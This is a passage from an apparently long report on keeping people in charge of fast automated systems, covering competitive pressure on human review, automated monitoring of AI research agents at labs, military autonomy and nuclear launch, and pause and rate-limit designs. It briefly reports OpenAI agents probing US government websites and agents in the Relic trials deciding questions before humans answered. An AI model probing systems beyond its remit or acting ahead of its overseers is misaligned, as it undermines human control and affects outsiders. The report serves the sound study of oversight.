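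A human reviewer would then have ten times as many mistakes to catch as the manager thinks, and she might catch them if she finds different things hard. But the paper points out that a different kind of model, or a mathematical proof that the code is correct, could do this as well. The paper reserves a narrower role for people, who would decide what the system is supposed to do, answer for it, and stop it as a last resort.

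### How rivals change the calculation

The cost of delay depends on what competitors do. If every firm takes a day to review its work, none loses customers because of the delay. Suppose two firms each bear the full loss from accidents, so review saves each firm $50 per action and costs it $20. Suppose also that if only one firm drops its reviewers, it takes $40 of business per action from the other because it is faster. The table shows the first firm's result per action, compared with both firms keeping their reviewers.

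| | Rival keeps reviewers | Rival drops reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps reviewers** | $0 | −$40 |
| **Firm drops reviewers** | +$10 | −$30 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm does better by dropping its reviewers. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop them, and each ends up $30 worse off than if both had kept them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Liability can't solve it here, because the firms already pay for all the harm they cause. They need a law that binds them both, or an agreement that lets each check whether the other is complying.

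The result depends on the $40 of business that speed wins. If speed won only $20, each firm would do better to keep its reviewers whatever the other did. The human role can therefore survive competition without an agreement between firms, as long as the business a firm gains by skipping review is worth less than the accident losses that review prevents, minus the cost of review. Amdahl's law suggests that this condition gets harder to meet as machines get faster, at least in work with few other slow steps.

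### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this kind of argument from firms to whole societies. People influence the economy, the state and culture partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and partly because these systems can't run without them. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, and a company has to take account of employees who could refuse an order or leave. If AI does their work, this second kind of influence shrinks, even if no machine seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to those that don't. Losses of influence could also reinforce each other, since people who matter less to the economy may find it harder to get political protection.

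Inside an organisation, a person might move from in the loop to on the loop, and eventually out of it, where she only reads a summary of what the machine did. Each step saves money, and the good record from the previous step makes the next one look safe.

Anthropic's research platform shows how small the human role can become for good reasons. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the platform at a time in August 2026. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system looked for problems afterwards and sent about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. If people had spent ten seconds on each of the billion decisions, the company would have needed more than 17,000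 full-time reviewers. The arrangement seems reasonable, but under it people see almost nothing of what the agents do.

Kulveit and colleagues are persuasive about the incentives of individual firms, but extending their argument to whole societies is more speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. People who are losing their jobs can still vote, and they might interrupt that progress while their votes count. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them. A supporter of the theory could answer that younger voters protect pensioners because they expect to grow old themselves, and that workers displaced by machines may have no such allies. Either way, the outcome depends on politics as well as competition.

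### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that change will be slow enough for institutions to keep up. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, and argue that each has its own timescale. Where mistakes are dangerous, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators limit how fast it can spread. Even if a new model becomes available overnight, a hospital still has to test it, train its staff and settle who is liable if it harms a patient.

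If they are right, human roles will last in such places even if no firm particularly wants to keep them. Amdahl's law supports their argument, because the slow steps around a reviewer also reduce what a firm gains by removing her.

Self-driving taxis fit this account quite well. Google began its project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Drivers stayed behind the wheel for eleven years in an industry that aimed to replace them. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave up the robotaxi business the next year. Because Cruise needed permits to operate, one accident cost it far more than the damages for a single injury. But Waymo did eventually remove its drivers. Institutions slowed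 their removal and set conditions on it, but the third premise requires more than that if "last" means longer than about a decade.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that effects that start gradually may not stay gradual. It concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that adoption will speed up. Software provides better evidence of that. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from low single digits to more than 80% in about 15 months, with no regulator to satisfy or patients to protect. Institutional limits can preserve a human role only where institutions have some power over the work, and they have had very little over AI research.

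### How much of AI research AI does

In its September 2026 figures, Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that the share of the company's AI research at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. No measured area had reached level 5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* called the figures one of the most detailed public views of how such companies work. Anthropic produced them itself from internal records such as messages between staff.

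A person who supervises a level 4 task may still decide whether its result is accepted. Anthropic's scale measures how much of the work she has handed over, but not how well she checks the result.

People still contribute a lot at OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day they worked themselves. Before June, the agents worked fewer hours than the people. Yet over the last six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the company's research priorities.

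Anthropic has tested whether Claude can suggest a better next step in a research project than the one the researcher chose. It deliberately picked 129 moments when the researcher had chosen an unproductive path, and another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whose next step was better. The best model's suggestion won 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, although it does suggest that its judgment is improving.

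Competition protects the role of people who improve the work. A company that removed the researchers who get its agents out of dead ends would fall behind. Competition gives much less protection to people whose job is to prevent harm to outsiders. The OpenAI figures are evidence mainly about the first group, whose protection weakens as agents need less help. At Anthropic, the rate at which staff correct Claude or take over from it has fallen steadily for a year.

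How quickly this happens depends partly on whether AI research speeds itself up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power if each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capability made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. They stress how uncertain both numbers are. They also distinguish research that AI could do as well and as cheaply as people from research it does alone, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people employed after AI had matched them.

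### Companies that tried to slow down

AI developers face a choice very like the two firms', and several have said so publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would accomplish much less because the main effect would be to change who was in front. Verification is also harder than it was for nuclear arms, since a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

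In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together, but did not ask for a pause.

OpenAI slowed down that summer, after the attack on Hugging Face. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems, and the computing power used for training experiments on models of Astra's class fell by a further 59% in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of that fall, so total computing power for the training work OpenAI analysed hardly changed. The restriction may still have served its purpose, since the company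 was worried about Astra in particular. It did much less to slow AI research as a whole, and anyone who designs a pause has to decide how the idle computers will be used. In late September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* that the company had paused training again, after its agents had probed US government websites.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and for government regulation. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted nine hours in which the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace. They agreed less on how to get there. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang thought companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg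 of Meta wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition with China and the pursuit of profit among the other obstacles. (A later section covers military competition.)

Since then the companies have asked for more oversight, but governments have done little. On September 29 the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, which called for mandatory audits and for government power to block the training or release of a model. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, under which each company would have to prove its safeguards before going further. Ya Libnan's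 *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. He may be right about who would benefit, because audits and embedded inspectors have fixed costs that weigh more on a firm with ten employees than on Anthropic. That is a good reason to exempt small firms whose models pose little danger, but it doesn't remove the dilemma among the large ones.

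Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards, without waiting for its competitors, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to work on safety and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

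Amodei argues that one company's good example can spread because job candidates and customers reward it and competitors then copy it. If so, competition sometimes favours safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company which races towards superintelligence to set an example also pushes others to race. He thinks it could set the same example from second place.

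The delay is evidence against the strongest claim about competition, that no company will ever give up speed for safety unless its rivals do too. But it is only one case, and it may have been unusually easy because Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before announcing the delay. It could afford to wait six weeks far more easily than most firms.

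## The use of force and nuclear launch

A ship's crew facing an incoming missile can't put off a decision for six weeks, as Anthropic could with a training run. War is a hard test for all three premises in the defence of human roles, because mistakes kill people and the enemy punishes delay. But the time people have to decide varies enormously. Axios quoted Sam Altman as saying in 2024 that he had never heard anyone argue for letting AI decide on nuclear launches, or against using it to intercept incoming missiles. He saw a grey area between these, such as when a plane is on its way to bomb South Korea and there is no time to consult a human.

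| Decision | Time available | What limits the time |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a missile | Seconds, sometimes a minute | The missile's speed |
| Selecting a target | Minutes to days | Whether the target moves, and how many targets commanders want |
| Launching nuclear weapons on warning of an attack | Minutes | The missiles' flight time, and a policy of being ready to fire before they land |

### Missile interception

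An anti-ship missile flying at 900 metres a second arrives 22 seconds after it comes into view 20 kilometres away. If an interceptor needs ten seconds to reach it, the crew has 12 seconds to decide. If eight missiles arrive together, one operator has a second and a half for each. Navies have therefore long used weapons such as the Phalanx gun, which can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles without further orders.

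Most supporters of human control accept this. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). A ship's gun shoots at objects within a few kilometres for as long as the captain leaves it switched on. The captain can decide beforehand that anything approaching at that speed during a battle is a threat, and 22 more seconds of thought would rarely change that judgment. The first premise therefore has little force here, provided the object really is a missile.

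On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air and missile defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a raid, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had misclassified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they had little information about what else was in the air. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

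On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, writes that the officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired anyway. Requiring human approval would not have been enough to prevent both shootdowns, because a person had approved the shot at the Tornado.

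The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had faced nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board found that crews had learned to trust largely automatic software, which suited a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control. Commanders could also have reconsidered the automatic settings before the war, when they had more time to decide.

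### Lavender and the number of targets

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into how Israel chose targets in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about a program called Lavender, which scored people on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. After checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the program about 90% accurate, the army let staff adopt its lists. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

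The Israeli army denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that a strike would be lawful. The six officers were anonymous and may not be typical of the army, but their claims are specific enough that investigators with access to the records could confirm or refute them.

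If the officers are right, checking all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours. At an hour per name, 100 analysts would have needed about 46 working days. An error rate of 10% would mean that Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking a target's sex would catch only the errors where the program had marked a woman.

Reviewers had only 20 seconds to decide because commanders wanted a great many targets and assigned too few people to check them, not because anything physical forced that pace. The officers described constant pressure from above to produce more targets. They also said the army preferred to bomb these men at home, often at night, because they were easier to find there. Hours could pass between locating a man and striking, and some bombs hit houses that the target had already left. An army at war has reason to hurry, since a fighter it leaves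 alone this week may kill someone next week. That justifies examining the most dangerous suspects first, but not giving everyone on the list only 20 seconds.

The law of war also requires an attacker to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Knowing the target's name is not enough for this, because the judgment depends on who else is in the house. According to the officers, the army replaced much of this judgment with a fixed allowance, which in the first weeks let a strike on a junior militant kill 15 or 20 civilians. The army said it assessed each strike individually. On the officers' account, the second premise fails almost completely, because the person approving the strike contributed only permission.

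### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. It allows the military to build and use autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

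The directive requires developers to test weapons in realistic conditions, train operators and give them clear procedures for switching a weapon off. A weapon must keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this requirement for urgent military need.

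Some weapons don't need this senior approval, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and shoot only at objects. The exemption therefore covers problems of both delay and volume. An operator must be able to stop such a weapon before it does unacceptable damage. White's death suggests that this condition is hard to meet, since one wrong shot can do that much damage.

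Critics object mostly to the word "appropriate". The Arms Control Association points out that the 2023 revision again left the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. Different weapons need different levels of judgment, so no single fixed standard would suit both interceptors and air strikes. But without any criterion, it is hard to show that a weapon breaks the rule. CNAS (2023), a think tank in Washington, noted that the phrase had been central to the American position in UN talks, so changing it would have been very significant. The directive also doesn't cover cyberweapons or mines, and Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic notes that it doesn't bind the CIA.

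The directive would not treat a process like the one Abraham described as an autonomous weapon. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if a machine found and ranked them. If an officer approves a name in 20 seconds and an aircraft then bombs the house, a person has selected the target. The directive still requires appropriate judgment in such a case, but not the two rounds of senior approval.

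The Pentagon's other guidelines on responsible AI are in a memo and are less binding. In October 2026, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

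In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, so a newer text may already have replaced the 2023 one.

### The case for speed and the case for limits

Commanders have good reasons to want weapons that can act without human approval. An operator can't approve a drone's strike if the enemy has jammed the radio link, and soldiers under attack may die while someone reviews the response. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, arguing that the pace of war was changing faster than the process to support it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, which turned to drones because it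 had fewer conventional weapons.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported the contents of the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. In this report's terms, the human gate would become a switch. The doctrine also says that fast wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but it warns against relying on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine and the official's response could both be true, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future.

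One argument against human review is that a slower military could lose to a faster rival, much as a slower firm could lose customers. This is convincing when both sides are shooting at each other and the faster one survives. It is much weaker for a strike on a building that will still be there next week, because the enemy's speed doesn't shorten the time available to check the address. Some targeting experts hope that AI will help with that check, for example by comparing a target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine. This could give people more time for the doubtful cases.

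The first humanitarian argument for limiting autonomous weapons is that they are hard to predict. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the ICRC contrasted them with a bullet, whose path a soldier can predict. A commander who doesn't know what a weapon will hit can't judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. This objection weakens as weapons become more reliable. The ICRC also says that people should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines, an objection that applies however reliable the machines are. Anyone who holds this view has to accept that a ban might lead to more deaths if machines eventually make fewer mistakes than soldiers. But a ban on targeting people would still allow the automatic defences that most clearly save lives.

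Diplomats have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for over a decade under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. On November 21, 2026, a five-day conference in Geneva ended with an agreement to spend two more years developing an "instrument" on them. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted by the end of the year.

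Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks were held under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The month before, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The consensus rule also slows diplomacy. States could avoid it by negotiating a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997, but such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined, which might not include those with the most advanced weapons.

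### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government was partly about who may set limits on military AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", and the company objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company considers AI not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic could therefore drop that objection if the technology improves. In March, after months of negotiation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which shut it out of military contracts.

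On August 27, a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. But on September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority was concerned about restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge argued that Congress had written the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company openly building safety limits into its product was different.

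The June presidential memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, note in an article that the memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command, not with outside regulators.

The government has a serious point, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and soldiers need to know whether their equipment will work. Anthropic also has a point. US law has no general rule that a person must approve each strike, so "all lawful uses" could include weapons the company believes would kill the wrong people. A company doesn't have to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, though the government can then buy from someone else. Congress could settle the question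 by setting a limit itself, which would have an authority that a supplier's contract lacks and would be known to commanders before a battle.

### Petrov's judgment

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was monitoring early-warning satellites from a bunker near Moscow. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had been only about 50% sure. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warnings.

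Petrov used knowledge that didn't come from the satellites when he reasoned that five missiles were too few for a first strike. A program could have applied the same rule, but nobody had included it. Automating the rule would also be dangerous, because an enemy who learned of it could start with five missiles. Petrov had little time and decided before anyone could confirm that he was right. He told the BBC in 2013 that he was relieved only 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

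Petrov may not have prevented a war alone. He could not launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. But he believed that his colleagues, professional soldiers used to obeying orders, would have passed the alarm on. If he was right, whether the alarm went up the chain of command depended on who happened to be on duty that night.

His scepticism was reasonable, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm a year and a real attack happens once in 1,000 years. Only about one alarm in 1,001 would then be real. Suppose also that a second sensor checks each alarm, always detects a real attack, and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 10,000. In 10,000 years there would be ten real attacks and one false alarm that both sensors reported, so about 91% of confirmed alarms would be real. These rates are invented, and the chance of a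 real attack is much higher in a crisis. The calculation also requires the sensors to fail independently, which they may not do if the same software interprets data from both.

### A president with minutes to decide

A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15. After officers had assessed the warning and briefed the president, fewer than ten minutes might remain to order a launch before the missiles landed. The president would have full authority to refuse, but almost all the information available would have come through the warning system. An adviser could say how likely an attack seemed that week, much as Petrov asked himself what a real attack would look like. Even so, a president who accepted the warning and picked an option from a prepared list would add little more to the decision than the officer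 with 20 seconds.

The president would still make the important decision of whether to wait. If the president does nothing, the missiles stay in their silos, whereas an automatic system could launch them without an order. The deadline also depends on policy. The United States keeps the option of firing its land-based missiles before an attack destroys them, but its submarines at sea would probably survive, and the president could order them to retaliate hours or days later. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so it has no need to launch on warning. Supporters of the American option argue that giving it up might tempt an enemy to strike the silos first. Policymakers have to weigh that danger against the risk of starting a nuclear war because of a false alarm.

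Automation can even reduce the pressure on leaders. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes a Soviet system called Perimeter, which leaders could activate in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a deep bunker could order a launch. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but kept people in the final step. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on the system, argued that it made leaders less likely to launch on a doubtful warning, because they knew their country could retaliate even if they were dead.

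Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the US defence authorisation act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly called on nuclear states to maintain human control over command systems that use AI, although the United States and Russia voted against the resolution.

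None of these commitments provides for inspection, and the American provision is a statement of policy with no penalty for breaking it. Still, they may last, because a state whose submarines can survive an attack gains little from letting a machine launch its missiles. The third premise therefore looks safer for the launch decision than for target selection. The pressure to automate is greater in detecting and assessing an attack, where faster analysis would give the president more time. The 2022 commitment covers that work because it mentions "informing" the decision. The statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision itself, so a government could replace an officer in Petrov's position with a program without violating it.

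## Ways of building human time into fast systems

Petrov had a few minutes to think because missiles take time to fly. Most automated systems don't allow that time, so designers who want a person to think before the system sends a payment or deletes a file have to build it in. They have four main ways of doing this.

| Design | What triggers it | What the machine does meanwhile | What the person decides |
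|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at irreversible steps | The system is about to do something nobody can undo | Waits, at least on that step | Whether the step goes ahead |
| Circuit breaker, rate limit or waiting period | A number reaches a limit, or someone requests a certain kind of action | Stops or slows down | Whether to change course in the time available |
| Anticipatory oversight | The start of a job, and each later review | Works within limits a person has set | What the system may do and when it must ask |
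| Automated enforcement | Every action | A second program allows, changes or blocks the action | The rules, and the cases the program passes on |

### Pausing at irreversible steps

Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to complete a task of 200 three-second steps, and a reviewer needs one minute to check each step. If the agent waits for her to check every step, the task takes three and a half hours. If it waits only at the two steps that can't be undone, such as sending a contract and deleting the old records, the task takes 12 minutes.

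A human checkpoint needs something that makes the agent wait. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) treat checkpoints as part of an application's written specification, alongside its agents, tools and data. Software outside the agents enforces the specification, so the pause doesn't depend on an agent choosing to wait. Their design also lets agents rearrange the application while it runs. The specification limits these changes, because an agent that could remove a checkpoint wouldn't be bound by it.

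The trials of *Relic*, an organisation of AI agents that runs without continuous human direction, illustrate a drawback of pausing agents to give people time. Four members of the research team, none of whom had helped build the system, tried two versions of its interface. In one, an AI secretary helped with delegated work but left them to make sense of the agents' tasks and reviews. In the other, the secretary summarised the tasks and reviews and raised only what needed human judgment. The second version was consistently easier to follow, but the agents still moved ahead while people were reading. Sometimes another agent with the authority to settle a question did so before the person had answered. Pausing the agents prevented this, but the whole organisation then had to wait for a human.

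Results from four colleagues of the designers are weak evidence of how much a better display helps. The finding about the difference in speed is more reliable, because someone who spends a minute reading a perfect summary is still a minute behind. *Relic* suggests several compromises, such as waiting only before irreversible actions, slowing some of the work, or letting another member decide after a deadline. The last turns the person's gate into a switch, because the work goes ahead if she doesn't answer.

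A gate fails if the designer puts it in the wrong place. An office can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't unsend an e-mail. A bank can recall a transfer only if the recipient hasn't spent the money. Several reversible steps can also have an irreversible effect together. If an agent cancels 30 orders from a small supplier in a week, it can reinstate any of them, but the supplier may have gone out of business by then.

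A partial pause also creates the risk that a reviewer will approve a proposal after the situation has changed. For example, she might start considering at 2:00 whether to delete a customer list and approve the deletion at 2:10, although another agent began using the list at 2:05. The system can guard against this by checking for relevant changes when she answers and asking again if it finds any. In a busy organisation, she might have to answer the same question several times.

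### The Flash Crash and its five-second pause

A circuit breaker automatically stops a process when a measurement crosses a limit, so nobody has to notice the problem first. The best-known case is from May 6, 2010, when US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated this "Flash Crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

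They traced the start of the crash to an investment firm that was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its portfolio against a fall in share prices. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The firm had set a program to sell at 9% of the market's recent trading volume, regardless of price. When other programs began trading the contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rose and the firm's program sold faster. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, defended the firm, saying it made less than 5% of the sales in the last three and a half minutes of the fall.

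In CME's account, which the SEC published, the E-mini then dropped 12.75 points, or about 1%, in roughly half a second. Almost half of that drop happened in five milliseconds, as the exchange filled stop orders for about 400 contracts. Stop orders are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level, so each sale can trigger the next by pushing the price down further. At 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

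The regulators' staff concluded that such a pause gives traders time to reassess their strategies and gives algorithms time to reset. Five seconds is long enough for a trader to notice that the market has stopped, and perhaps to cancel an order, but hardly long enough to find out why it stopped. CME said the pause let people enter, change or cancel orders, and CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes the purpose of a newer safeguard as a "momentary opportunity" to do the same. A halt also mechanically interrupts a chain of stop orders, because no sale can push the price lower while nobody can trade. The firm's program went on selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the pause evidently didn't lead the firm to switch it off.

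The pause therefore probably worked by letting orders collect, with little help from human judgment. People may have contributed more during the next twenty minutes or so, when long-term investors bought heavily. The timing suggests that the pause helped the recovery, but how much is uncertain. The SEC (2010) says only, in a slide, that the rebound "begins with" the pause, and CME has an interest in crediting its own safeguard.

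The halt covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Benzinga's *SEC Report* noted that trading firms often have their own pauses. That afternoon, many of their systems stopped automatically so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation. This gave them time to judge, and some sensibly decided not to trade until they understood what was happening, but the market stayed open without them. Some sellers found no buyers except at "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expects to trade, and a few shares sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

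Letting each firm pause to think made things worse for everyone still trading. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading in a share on every US exchange at once, initially for five minutes after a 10% move. That gives a trader time to read the news, call a colleague and withdraw a mistaken order.

Longer pauses can still fail. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On January 7, the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in only a minute or two, apparently because investors were rushing to sell before the market closed. They had used the pause to think, and selling quickly made sense for each of them. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

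### Rate limits and waiting periods

A rate limit caps how much a system can do in a given time. It works even if nobody has noticed a fault, and it lets an organisation calculate the most it can lose before a person responds:

largest loss = actions per minute × loss per action × minutes to respond

If an agent can make ten payments a minute of up to $500 each, and its supervisor needs 30 minutes to respond, the company can lose at most $150,000. A company that could afford to lose only $50,000 would have to cut the limit to about three payments a minute or have the supervisor respond sooner. The limit also stops a fault from growing ever faster, which is what makes a long delay so dangerous in a self-reinforcing process.

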